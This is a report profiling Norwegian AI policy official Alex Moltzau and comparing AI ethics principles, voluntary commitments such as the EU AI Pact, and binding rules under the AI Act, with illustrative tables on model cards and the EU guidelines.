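# Alex Moltzau on AI ethics principles and responsible AI frameworks

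## Who Alex Moltzau is and what he has written

Alex Moltzau is a Norwegian official who works on government policy for artificial intelligence (AI). As a student in Oslo, he set out to write an article about AI every day for 500 days. He later coordinated policy and ethics work at Norway's largest AI research consortium. He then went to Brussels on loan to the European Commission while it was implementing the EU's new AI law, and returned to Norway to help set up an AI unit in the government.

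Over roughly the same years, the EU changed its approach to AI, and Moltzau has worked both before and after the change. In 2019 the EU's main text on the conduct of AI developers was a set of ethics principles on how people should build and use AI, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Since 1 August 2024 it has had a binding law, the AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages.

### Five hundred days of articles

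The fullest description of the writing project is a speaker's notice from Oslo Big Data Day, *Alex Moltzau . Associate at KPMG Norway*, for his talk about what it is like to write on AI every day. When the organisers wrote it, he was more than halfway to day 500, and they expected him to be close to day 300 by the time of the talk. The notice therefore does not show whether he reached day 500. The organisers also placed him among the top 50 writers on AI on Medium, a publishing platform, but gave no basis for the ranking.

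He was a full-time student at the University of Oslo at the time, and had spent the previous year as a consultant in KPMG's international development practice. His education covered management, anthropology, political science and computer science. He ran a research community, AI Social Research, and headed a working group on climate and sustainability in NORDE, the digital ethics council of the Norwegian Computer Society. The organisers said he was interested in bringing together people who know social science theory and people who develop and introduce technology.

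Two details in the notice bear on AI ethics. The first is that he had read most of the world's national AI strategies, which are government plans that typically cover research money, skills and industry, often with some pages on ethics. These were a new kind of document. The Nordic research funder NordForsk, in its *References and literature*, dates Finland's first to 2017, Sweden's to 2018, Denmark's to 2019 and Norway's to 2020. "Most" is hard to check because the organisers gave no count, but reading even a good part of them would have given a student an unusually wide view of what governments were promising. The second detail is that he was trying to connect AI with the climate crisis, a subject that recurs at nearly every later stage of his career.

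### NORA, Brussels and the return to Oslo

His next notable post was at NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium, a publicly owned body of 11 universities and university colleges and five research institutes. According to his OECD profile, *Alex Moltzau*, he led NORA's coordinating work on policy and ethics for several years, and in that time saw AI policy move from a general approach towards specialised frameworks for particular fields, especially healthcare. He also mapped Norway's AI research laboratories and projects, and then the government's own AI projects. He describes the second map less favourably than the profile does. In *Innspill fra Alex Moltzau til Digitaliseringsstrategien*, a submission to the Norwegian government, he wrote that the quality of its data falls quickly and that maintaining it may take more active work.

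A later profile, *Alex Moltzau*, from the Centre for Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge, credits him with more. The centre writes that he helped to start both the "AI billion", the largest funding scheme for AI research in Norway's history, and the health policy work that led to a national plan for AI in health care. He also sat on the ministry committee that managed an agreement on AI between Norway and the US Department of Energy. Many people lobby for a funding scheme of that size, and a short biography cannot show how much he contributed to it or to the health policy work.

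From NORA he went to the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps to implement the AI Act and enforces its rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, he joined on the day the office began operating, as a seconded national expert, an official whom a government lends to the Commission. Norway's digitalisation ministry sent him. Norway is not an EU member, but it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area, and its government was preparing to apply the AI Act at home, so it had reason to want someone at the office.

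He worked in the regulation and compliance unit, one of five in the office. His main tasks were the AI Pact, a Commission initiative in which organisations voluntarily pledge to prepare early for the AI Act, and regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a company develops or tests an AI system with a regulator's guidance. The Centre for Science and Policy also mentions recruitment and events as part of his work at the new office.

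In March 2025, while still at the AI Office, he spent two days in Cambridge as a policy fellow, meeting lawyers, computer scientists and policy researchers. The Centre for Science and Policy published the six questions he brought. He asked whether general-purpose models would dominate the work of the AI Act's scientific panel in the coming years, or whether narrower high-risk uses would get more of its attention. He also asked how the AI Office deals with environmental concerns along the AI value chain when it drafts detailed rules under the Act. The questions are about the closest thing to a record of his thinking during his Brussels years, but they do not show what positions he held.

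Later that month the Norwegian government announced KI Norge ("AI Norway"), the unit he would join. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) presented it as an arena for innovative and responsible use of AI and as one part of the national system for governing AI. KI Norge sits inside the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir. In *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, Kragh (2026) reported for the Norwegian School of Economics that the minister formally launched it in mid-June 2026. KI Norge's head, Hans Christian Holte, told Kragh that the unit should both speed up the use of AI and promote ethical and responsible use, and that he saw no contradiction between the two. He wants it to stay fairly small and to work through other bodies.

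Moltzau's title there is co-rapporteur on AI compute, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, and his current work concerns how much of it Norway has. The Centre's profile of him is the most recent evidence of his post, but it is undated and may be some months old, since it describes him as still setting up the unit. If it is still accurate, his day-to-day work is now closer to infrastructure than to ethics.

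### What he wrote, and what others wrote about him

Moltzau's work history is easier to establish than his opinions. This report does not use his daily essays as sources, though they would be the obvious place to look for his views.

That leaves one text he wrote alone, the submission to the Norwegian government. It is short and in Norwegian, and he marked it as unconnected to any organisation or employer. Its one recommendation is that the state set up a national coordinating unit for AI in the public sector. He states his opinions in the first person.

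He shares the credit for everything else. He and Robindra Prabhu wrote *Castles in the sand?* (2024), about how public bodies and academics can work together in sandboxes. It is probably the article that the Cambridge centre says was published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. He also belonged to a 23-member group that made joint recommendations on ethical AI to the Nordic countries. The member list in Nordic Innovation's *Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group* includes professors and people from IKEA, Novo Nordisk and H&M. Nobody outside the group can tell which member argued for what.

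His name also appears in work that expresses an institution's position. The slides of the European AI Office's *EU AI Act* end with his name and title, but they contain the Commission's explanation of its own law. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) acknowledges him among those who contributed in a personal capacity, which doesn't mean he agrees with everything in it.

The conference notice and the OECD and Cambridge profiles are biographies published by others. The people described in such texts usually supply or approve them. They are good evidence for his posts, degrees and employers, but weaker evidence for how much difference he made.

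### Two theses, and what a model card records

Moltzau holds two master's degrees, and his OECD profile lists the subject of each thesis. For the first degree, in social data science at the University of Copenhagen, he mapped "sustainable AI", a term that usually covers both the environmental impact of AI systems and their use for environmental purposes. The thesis continued his interest in climate from the 500-day project, and he later joined the OECD's expert group on compute and climate. For the second degree, a European master's in AI for public services run by four technical universities, he wrote about the potential use of model cards in the public sector.

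A model card is a short, standardised document in which the people responsible for an AI model describe its purpose and how well it works. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Cards made with the U.S. government's *Model Card Generator* describe a model's intent, data, architecture and performance for readers with and without technical training. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Model Card Guidebook & Template* compares a model card to a nutrition label.

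Suppose a municipality wants a model to rank job applications for its care homes. The headings below come from *Model Card Lite v3*, a template adapted from the 2019 paper, and the entries are invented examples.

| Heading | What the municipality might write |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Puts applications in order for a recruiter, who reads all of them. Out of scope: rejecting anyone automatically. |
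| Factors | Results may differ with the applicant's age and first language. |
| Metrics | How often the model ranks near the bottom someone whom recruiters would have interviewed, for each group of applicants. |
| Ethical considerations | The ranking affects people's livelihoods. Some applications contain health information. |
| Caveats | The model learned from the municipality's past hiring and may repeat its habits. |

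The card is useful because it forces someone to fill in the awkward boxes. A recruiter who reads the last row knows to be suspicious of the ranking, and a journalist or a union can ask what the error rates were. But the people who fill in the card are the ones who want to use the model, and bad numbers on the card do not stop anyone from switching the model on.

Public bodies have a particular reason to want something like this. *AI product cards* (Celepija, Palmero Aprosio and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread of AI through the public sector as scattered and fragmented, and proposes that public administrations use formal documentation cards that stay linked to a system's code. Moltzau's remark about the ageing map of government projects points to a similar difficulty, which is that documentation goes out of date unless somebody has the job of maintaining it.

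### Principles, commitments and rules

Whether the municipality has to write a card depends on which of three kinds of norm applies to it. People who discuss AI ethics often don't distinguish between them.

A **principle** is a general statement of how people should build and use AI, such as "AI systems should treat people fairly". The municipality can agree with it and change nothing, and no authority will take action against it. The principle also leaves fairness undefined. Fairness might mean that the model makes mistakes equally often for older and younger applicants, or that it ranks equal shares of each group near the top, and a model can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

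A **voluntary commitment** is a promise by a named organisation to do something specific. If the municipality announces that it will publish a model card for every model it uses by the end of the year, outsiders can check in January whether it did. If it didn't, they can embarrass it, but they ordinarily can't have it fined. The municipality also chose what to promise, and organisations tend to promise what they can already do.

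An **enforceable rule** applies whether or not the municipality agrees with it, and an authority can act if it is broken. The AI Act is such a law, and its requirements depend on the risk. According to the European AI Office, the Act prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, and places requirements on high-risk ones, including AI in employment. A model that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Chatbots that could pass for a human must be disclosed as AI. National supervisors enforce the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models.

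The same document can fall under any of these headings. The US federal government's toolkit offers the model card as a resource, while Virginia's guidebook lists it as a requirement for state agencies. A model card's status in a given place depends on who demands it and what happens to an organisation that refuses.

Keeping a voluntary promise also does not guarantee compliance with the law. The AI Act requires technical documentation, and Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, found that existing templates do not both cover a system's whole life cycle and meet the Act's requirements. They wrote new ones for data, models and applications. A municipality that published its card on time could still fall short of its legal duty. Nordea, a Nordic bank, states in its eight principles for responsible AI that following ethical norms does not automatically mean complying with the law,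 or vice versa.

Principles still matter once a law exists. Nordea, a large bank, based its eight internal principles on the guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019, which have no legal force. The AI Act also adds no rules for minimal-risk AI, such as spam filters and AI in video games. Other laws still apply to these systems, including data protection law, but beyond those their makers have only principles and their own promises to guide them.

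## The EU guidelines and the OECD principles of 2019

For its internal principles, Nordea used the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group of the European Commission published on 8 April 2019. Six weeks later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles. Neither text is legally binding. They share much of their vocabulary, and some people worked on both. But the EU group wrote for those who build and use AI systems, while the OECD also wrote for governments.

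### How the EU guidelines work

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Many sets of AI principles already existed, and Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the group wanted to avoid adding another list that an organisation could adopt for publicity and then ignore. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission, so she writes as an insider. The group started with a broad ambition and worked down to questions that a developer could answer.

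The aim of the EU guidelines is "trustworthy AI", which has three components. An AI system, and the people and processes around it, should be lawful. They should also be ethical, because the law is sometimes out of date or doesn't cover an issue, and robust, both technically and socially, because well-meaning people can still build something that does harm. The group considered all three components necessary, but none sufficient alone.

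Below these, the group set out four ethical principles based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people should be able to find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. An engineer can't do much with "fairness" on its own, so the group derived seven requirements from the four principles, split each into narrower topics, and wrote an assessment list with questions about every requirement.

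The table applies the requirements to the municipality that wants a model to rank job applications for its care homes. The questions are made-up examples of what the municipality would have to ask.

| Requirement | Some of what it includes | A question for the municipality |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by people, human control | Does the recruiter have time to disagree with the ranking? |
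| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, a fallback plan | What happens to applications on a day when the model fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of data, access to data | Who can see the health information in an application? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, openness about the use of AI | Do applicants know that a model ranks them? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Does the model push down applicants with another first language? |
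| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy | How much energy does the model use? |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, redress | Where can a rejected applicant complain? |

In the fifth row, the principle of fairness leads to the requirement of non-discrimination, then to the topic of unfair bias, and finally to a question about first languages. To answer it, the municipality has to know each applicant's first language, which means collecting more personal data and so conflicts with the third row. The group knew about such conflicts and advised weighing them and documenting the choice. It added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But the municipality itself weighs the conflicts and decides whether its own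 trade-off is acceptable.

### From the December draft to the final checklist

AI HLEG published a first version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. It had two components, five principles and ten requirements. The extra principle, compared with the final version, was beneficence, the duty to do good. The first component, "ethical purpose", grouped fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical values.

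A six-week public consultation brought in more than 500 comments. Many commenters objected to treating obedience to the law as part of having an ethical purpose, because a company might then come to see legal duties as optional, or offer its ethics as a reason for not regulating it. The group had a small legal task force review the text, separated "lawful" from "ethical", and repeated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation. The geographic scope also changed, because the draft promoted trustworthy AI "made in Europe" and commenters wanted the framework to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever its makers were.

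Other comments conflicted, with some people finding the draft too pessimistic about AI and others too optimistic. Both commenters and members were most divided over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could learn any intellectual task a human can. According to Smuha, the members argued about whether to include it as a risk until the last hour of their last meeting.

The assessment list was the least tested part of the guidelines. The group had planned to try it on a few real cases before publication but ran out of time, since it had nine months for the guidelines and was also preparing a second report on policy and investment. It proposed a public pilot instead. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations could try the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and respond through a survey, interviews or an online forum.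 The group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a web tool and a PDF. It is a self-assessment, so nobody outside the organisation checks the answers.

An independent group, not the European Commission, wrote the guidelines. The Commission backed the seven requirements on the day of publication, and its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed how practical the guidance was.

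### The OECD's principles

The OECD developed its principles in a similar way. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, a committee of government representatives turned their work into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. The principles resemble the EU guidelines partly because the two groups of experts were connected. Smuha notes that several members of the EU group also sat on the OECD's, that the Commission had a seat on the OECD group, and that the OECD took up the term "trustworthy AI".

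OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- It should be transparent and explainable.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
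- The people and organisations behind it should be accountable for it.

In the second half, the OECD recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster data and computing infrastructure for AI, shape a suitable policy environment, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Moltzau later held jobs related to two of these recommendations. The policy advice includes controlled environments for testing AI systems, the idea behind regulatory sandboxes, and the infrastructure advice covers compute.

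A country that adopts an OECD recommendation makes a political commitment, and the other members expect it to do its best to carry out the recommendation. The G20, a forum of large economies, includes countries that had not adopted the OECD's AI principles, such as China and Russia. In June 2019 its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

The OECD has since revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024 it added references to misinformation amplified by AI, misuse of systems outside their intended purpose, and environmental sustainability. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

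Moltzau is a member of the OECD's expert group on compute and climate, but this does not show that he helped write the principles or their 2024 wording on sustainability. The experts who prepared the principles had finished by February 2019, and the network that includes the OECD's current expert groups dates from February 2020.

### The two texts compared

| | EU guidelines | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|
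| Addressee | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, except consumers | Everyone with an active role in an AI system, and governments |
| Level of detail | Four principles, seven requirements, and questions on each | Five principles and five recommendations, each a few paragraphs at most |
| Follow-up | A pilot in 2019 and a final checklist in 2020 | Reports to the OECD's Council, a policy observatory, two revisions |

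Smuha considers the OECD principles relatively abstract, and she has a point. Much of the text comes with qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful". A municipality could tell its applicants very little and still argue it had met the transparency principle. The EU group was more demanding. For example, it wanted systems above a certain level of risk to be open to audit.

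The OECD has followed up better than the EU group. The EU group called its draft a living document that would need regular updates, but its mandate ended in July 2020. The OECD has a permanent committee, which must report on the principles again by 2029 and at least every ten years after that. In its first such report, in 2024, the committee concluded that the principles were useful and still relevant. That was to be expected, since the committee is in charge of them, but it also found enough wrong with the text to prompt that year's revision. Neither arrangement lets outsiders check whether a particular company or public body follows the principles.

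### Metzinger's case against the guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and the best-known critic of the EU guidelines, was one of the few ethicists in the group that wrote them. In an op-ed published the same week as the guidelines, he called the text lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on its subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published excerpts in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

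Metzinger's complaint about the process centres on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, the two proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, Metzinger said, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Metzinger (2019) had already noted the loss of the red lines on a slide in March, three weeks before publication. Some of the same subjects remain in the guidelines as "critical concerns", which is much weaker than a ban.

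Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies and their lobby groups, half the total, compared with four ethics experts and ten members from consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, backed Metzinger's account and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as the main force behind the deletion. The account therefore comes from two people who lost the argument, though anyone can check that the words are missing.

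Industry was not responsible for everything Metzinger disliked. A section on long-term risks shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over it. Smuha likewise writes that members often did not divide by type of organisation on the most controversial points. She gives general intelligence and beneficence as examples but does not mention red lines. All 52 members, including Metzinger, signed the guidelines, although Smuha points out that any of them could have refused and written a dissent.

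Metzinger called what had happened **ethics washing**, which means displaying a commitment to ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders of a whole industry of ethics washing, in which companies cultivate ethical debates to put off regulation. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, having worked with him on passages that did not make it into the final text. The expert group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late, which supports the charge of delay.

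### A first step towards what?

Fanny Hidvegi, policy manager at the digital rights organisation Access Now, was also in the group. She and Daniel Leufer were friendlier to the result than Metzinger was. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, they supported the guidelines' aims but insisted that the guidelines "can only be a first step". They saw an advantage in basing the principles on fundamental rights, since courts and institutions already uphold rights and lawmakers could more easily turn such principles into rules later.

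They thought the group had neglected the law, naming "lawful" as the first component of trustworthy AI but then writing almost entirely about the second, "ethical". They wanted the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI, fill the gaps, strengthen enforcement and set red lines. They also asked it to clarify how organisations could endorse the guidelines, although according to the December draft the final version would set out a way to sign up. Access Now described the group as having a business majority. Klöver and Fanta counted fewer business members than that, but Access Now was right that the group had few members from civil society.

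Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that an expert group has no power to make law, so complaints that the text was voluntary were addressed to the wrong people. She also thinks the critics looked at one document in isolation, when plenty of EU law already applied to AI and nobody had declared a pause on new rules. In June 2019 the same group published its policy recommendations, asking the EU to explore binding regulation of the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. She sees the guidelines as one stage of a "continuous journey" towards governing AI, in which ethics and law each do something the other cannot.

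She was defending her own project, but later events mostly support her. The Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020, ten months after the guidelines, and proposed the AI Act in 2021. The ethics debate did not spare companies a law, if that was what they hoped. It may still have delayed the law by some months, and it may have softened the rules that followed, though that is harder to judge.

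Metzinger was no happier with the white paper. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, which he wrote with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and another member of the expert group, appeared in April 2020. They complained that the Commission had published the white paper without waiting for the group's final results and had removed nearly all the ethics. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been a "fig leaf". Yet the proposal they liked best was for compulsory checks on AI systems before sale, and they wanted these to reach beyond the sectors that the Commission considered high-risk. They now worried that the coming law had too little ethics in it, whereas a year earlier the worry had been that ethics was standing in for law.

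### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger's other objection does not depend on flaws in the process. He wrote that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A dishonest company with a robust and reliable AI system will be dishonest more effectively.

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, separates this objection from the quarrel about the expert group and traces it to a standard distinction in philosophy between reliance and trust. Relying on something means expecting it to work. Trust also involves expecting goodwill or commitment, which is why a person can betray you but a machine can only break down. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. The practical danger is that responsibility gets assigned to the model instead of the people behind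 it. If the municipality calls its ranking model trustworthy and the model treats an applicant badly, the people who bought it, built it and switched it on can answer for that, but the model can't.

After similar comments on the draft, the expert group added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthy AI" covers the whole arrangement around a system, including the people who develop, deploy and use it. This answers the objection for anyone who reads the paragraph, but it does less for people who see the term as a label on a product.

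Freiman accepts most of the criticism of trustworthy AI as a concept, while noting that some scholars reject that criticism. Braun, Bleher and Hummel, for instance, argue that people already trust guide dogs, prostheses and institutions. Several critics want to replace the term with "reliable AI", but Freiman expects that to fail because policymakers, companies and researchers in other fields already use the old term everywhere. He thinks correcting them would waste effort. He would rather see scholars examine whether the institutions behind AI deserve trust, and take public distrust seriously as a sign that power is shifting. He was right about the vocabulary, at least, as legislators and standard-setters still write about trustworthy AI.

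### Use in 2025 and 2026

The guidelines now serve mostly as a reference. A European Commission page last updated in May 2025 presents trustworthiness and the seven requirements as a guide for its AI legislation, and the preamble to the AI Act includes the seven as non-binding principles alongside the Act's own duties. They also appear in advice to people who work with AI. LIST's *Seven principles for achieving trustworthy AI* lists them on a Luxembourg website where developers can test models, and the University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems* repeats them for university staff, although the UK has left the EU. Both pages are undated, and they are weak evidence that anyone works through the list.

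The OECD counts 47 adherents to its principles, up from 42 in 2019. The definition of an AI system is probably the part of its text with the clearest legal effect. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use it in their laws, rules or guidance. A definition is easy to adopt because it commits the adopter only to a common understanding of what the rules are about.

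*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a report in the University of Southampton's repository, finds that the EU, OECD and British approaches emphasise similar values but that organisations still struggle to apply them in daily practice. In healthcare and law, it can be unclear what responsible design and deployment look like.

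## Voluntary commitments by companies and the AI Pact

Companies can turn the EU guidelines into internal rules, as Nordea (2026) did with its eight principles, which also take the OECD's recommendation into account. Seven of the principles match the seven EU requirements, with a few changes of name. The eighth is lawfulness, which the EU group had treated as a component of trustworthy AI rather than a requirement. Nordea lists some of the relevant laws, including the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its rules on financial markets. The bank uses "must" only in this principle and "should" in the other seven.

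Nordea's most specific commitments concern transparency. Its AI applications should never present themselves as human, and users should know when they are dealing with one unless it is obvious. If an application has a substantial impact on someone's life, the bank should be able to explain how the decision came about and how the model's output relates to its input. Nordea also divides fairness into equal treatment, equal access and inclusive design, but doesn't choose a measure of bias or set a limit on it.

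Customers can check some of Nordea's commitments themselves. Anyone can open the bank's chat service and see whether the bank discloses that it is automated, and a person who is refused a loan can ask for an explanation and judge the answer. An outsider would need error rates for different groups of customers to check for equal treatment, but Nordea's document contains no figures, targets or deadlines. The bank says it prepared the document "for information purposes only". Nordea's Sustainability and Ethics Committee approves the AI guidelines, advises the business areas and handles the ethical dilemmas they refer to it. The public can't see how many dilemmas reach the committee, or whether it has ever stopped a product.

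### How many Nordic firms had guidelines

In an August 2023 survey of Nordic business leaders, about half said their companies had taken no action to develop ethical guidelines for AI. Nordic Innovation published the results in March 2024 in *The Benefits of Ethical and Responsible AI for Nordic Businesses*. The consultancy Accenture wrote the report and ran the survey with the Rehumanize Institute. Accenture advises companies on AI, so it gains if they conclude that they need help.

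The survey covered 204 leaders in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Of these, 28% said they had developed formal guidelines, 22% had put them into operation across the organisation, and 49% had done nothing. Accenture treats all three as shares of everyone surveyed, or roughly 57, 45 and 100 people.

It is unclear whether the 22% are part of the 28%. The three shares add up to 99%, which suggests that each respondent picked one of three answers. In that case, half of the firms had guidelines, and fewer than half of those had put them into operation. If the 22% are instead part of the 28%, nearly four in five firms with guidelines had done so. Confirming either reading would require the wording of the question.

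On either reading, the figures probably make Nordic business look better than it is. The survey left out companies with 250 employees or fewer and included only leaders who knew about their company's responsible business initiatives. It is also out of date, since it predates the AI Act. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* (2025) has a newer Nordic sample of 120 respondents, but it belongs to a different survey series, so it can't show how much Accenture's percentages have changed.

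Accenture also asked why companies adopt responsible AI. The top three reasons were to enable the adoption of new technology, to be more commercially successful and to meet customers' expectations. These reasons are sensible, but they give a company little cause to keep an expensive promise when customers aren't checking whether it does.

### The Nordic expert group's recommendations

Accenture's report ends with five recommendations, mainly for companies. The Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group, which Nordic Innovation set up, made five others, most of which would require government action. Moltzau took part in the group as a senior adviser at NORA. The first column below follows Nordic Innovation's *Nordic AI experts launch five recommendations for ethical AI*, and the other two are inferences from what each proposal would require.

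| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Would anything bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| A joint Nordic strategy for ethical and responsible AI | The five governments | No. Governments can revise or neglect their own strategies. |
| A Nordic centre for ethical and responsible AI | Governments or Nordic bodies to pay for it, companies to use it | No. A centre that gives advice has no power over those who ask for it. |
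| Large language models for the Nordic languages | Governments, universities and developers | Only the terms of any public funding. |
| A skilled workforce and a competent society | Education ministries, schools, employers | Governments could change what schools teach. Employers could do as they liked. |
| More transparency about the sustainability of AI | Somebody to devise a standard method, developers to report their figures | Not unless a law or a large customer demanded the figures. |

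The group's main argument was that the Nordic countries were wasting regional strengths because they lacked a common approach. Nordic Innovation made this complaint although Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had each written a national strategy that emphasised ethical AI. The group was also motivated by competition. In Nordic Labour Journal's *Develop a Nordic AI strategy or get overtaken by multinationals*, Olivia Rekman, an adviser at Nordic Innovation, warned that companies like Microsoft would set the agenda if the region didn't invest in educating its workforce. The proposed centre fits that concern because it would concentrate on helping Nordic businesses to use AI. It would do no research and could start as a virtual organisation.

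The group was invited to meet the Nordic digital ministers at the end of August 2024. Its paper informed the Nordic prime ministers, according to the Centre for Science and Policy, but that does not mean they agreed to anything.

### How the AI Pact works

The European Commission's AI Pact has two parts. The first is a network that anyone can join, including charities, academics and civil servants, to attend webinars about the AI Act and exchange experience. In the second, named companies that provide or deploy AI systems make pledges about their own conduct. The Commission announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024. Its *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) describes a mix of multinationals and smaller European firms, in sectors from banking to aeronautics.

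The European AI Office (2024) drafted the pledges and revised them after comments from the network. Every signatory agrees to make "best efforts" to meet, or contribute to, three core commitments:

- It will adopt an AI governance strategy, to foster the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards compliance with the AI Act.
- It will map, as far as feasible, the AI systems it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk.
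- It will promote AI literacy among its staff, taking into account the people on whom they use the systems.

A signatory can then choose from an optional list of ten commitments for developers and seven for deployers. Developers can promise, for example, to keep logs that make a system traceable, or to mark AI-generated content so others can detect it. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants could promise to explain the decision to an applicant harmed by it, and to tell workers' representatives about AI systems used at the workplace.

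Most of these commitments are sensible, and some of the optional ones would take real effort. But nearly all the optional ones apply only "where relevant" and "to the extent feasible", which leaves companies a lot of discretion. The first core commitment is partly a promise to use more AI, which most companies were already willing to do. The AI Office also left requirements for general-purpose models out of the pledges because separate codes of practice would mostly cover them, so OpenAI could sign without promising anything about the models it is best known for.

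The pledges are also temporary. Each lasts from the day the company submits it until the matching part of the AI Act applies.

### What the signatories reported

Signatories agree to let the AI Office publish their commitments and to report on the results twelve months later. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), the office had received 105 reports by 15 December 2025, out of more than 230 signatories. This may not indicate poor compliance, because companies that joined later had not yet reached their deadline, and 105 is close to the number that signed at the start.

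The Commission's use of the reports is more doubtful. It announced that all signatories had started internal processes to meet the core commitments, although fewer than half had reported. It either had other information about the rest or took their word. Starting an internal process is also a low bar. The Commission credited more than half of the signatories with going beyond their commitments, for instance by reinforcing human oversight. But on its main page about the Pact, it describes over half as having pledged such measures, so it may have counted the same promises again as achievements. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* breaks down the signatories by region, role and industry but doesn't identify any company that met or missed a pledge.

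Tiffany Lam attended the anniversary event in Brussels on behalf of Jus Mundi, a legal technology company that had signed the pledges. In *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*, Lam (2026) reports that many companies had reused their data protection teams and procedures to prepare for the AI Act, and that larger firms had helped smaller ones. She was particularly struck by a discussion of London School of Economics research in which employees with AI tools saved about five hours a week, and those who also had proper training saved eleven. This finding is a good argument for AI literacy, but it has little to do with protecting people from high-risk systems.

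The Commission states that the pledges impose no legal obligations, and the text contains no penalty, outside audit or procedure for removing a signatory. A company that breaks its pledge therefore risks only bad publicity, and only if outsiders can see its conduct. Once the relevant part of the AI Act applies, an authority can act against a company that breaks the law, whether or not it signed a pledge.

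Signatories also gave the Commission feedback on the cost of complying with the AI Act, which the Commission used in preparing the Digital Omnibus, a set of proposed amendments to simplify the Act. It is a little awkward that a scheme for complying with a law early also helped companies argue for changing it, though regulators ought to know what their rules cost.

### Moltzau's role in the Pact

In its profile of Moltzau, the Centre for Science and Policy credits him with working directly with the Commissioner's team to put the Pact together and with helping to launch it. An earlier page from the centre describes a narrower role, gathering the signatories. The two accounts are compatible, though an initiative of this size also involved other people.

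According to the profile, the Pact had over 3,200 members and more than 230 pledgers when Moltzau left the AI Office. The Commission's figures from December 2025 match, with 3,265 members and a similar count of pledgers. Membership is a weak measure of commitment, since about 7% of members had signed a pledge and the rest had only joined a network.

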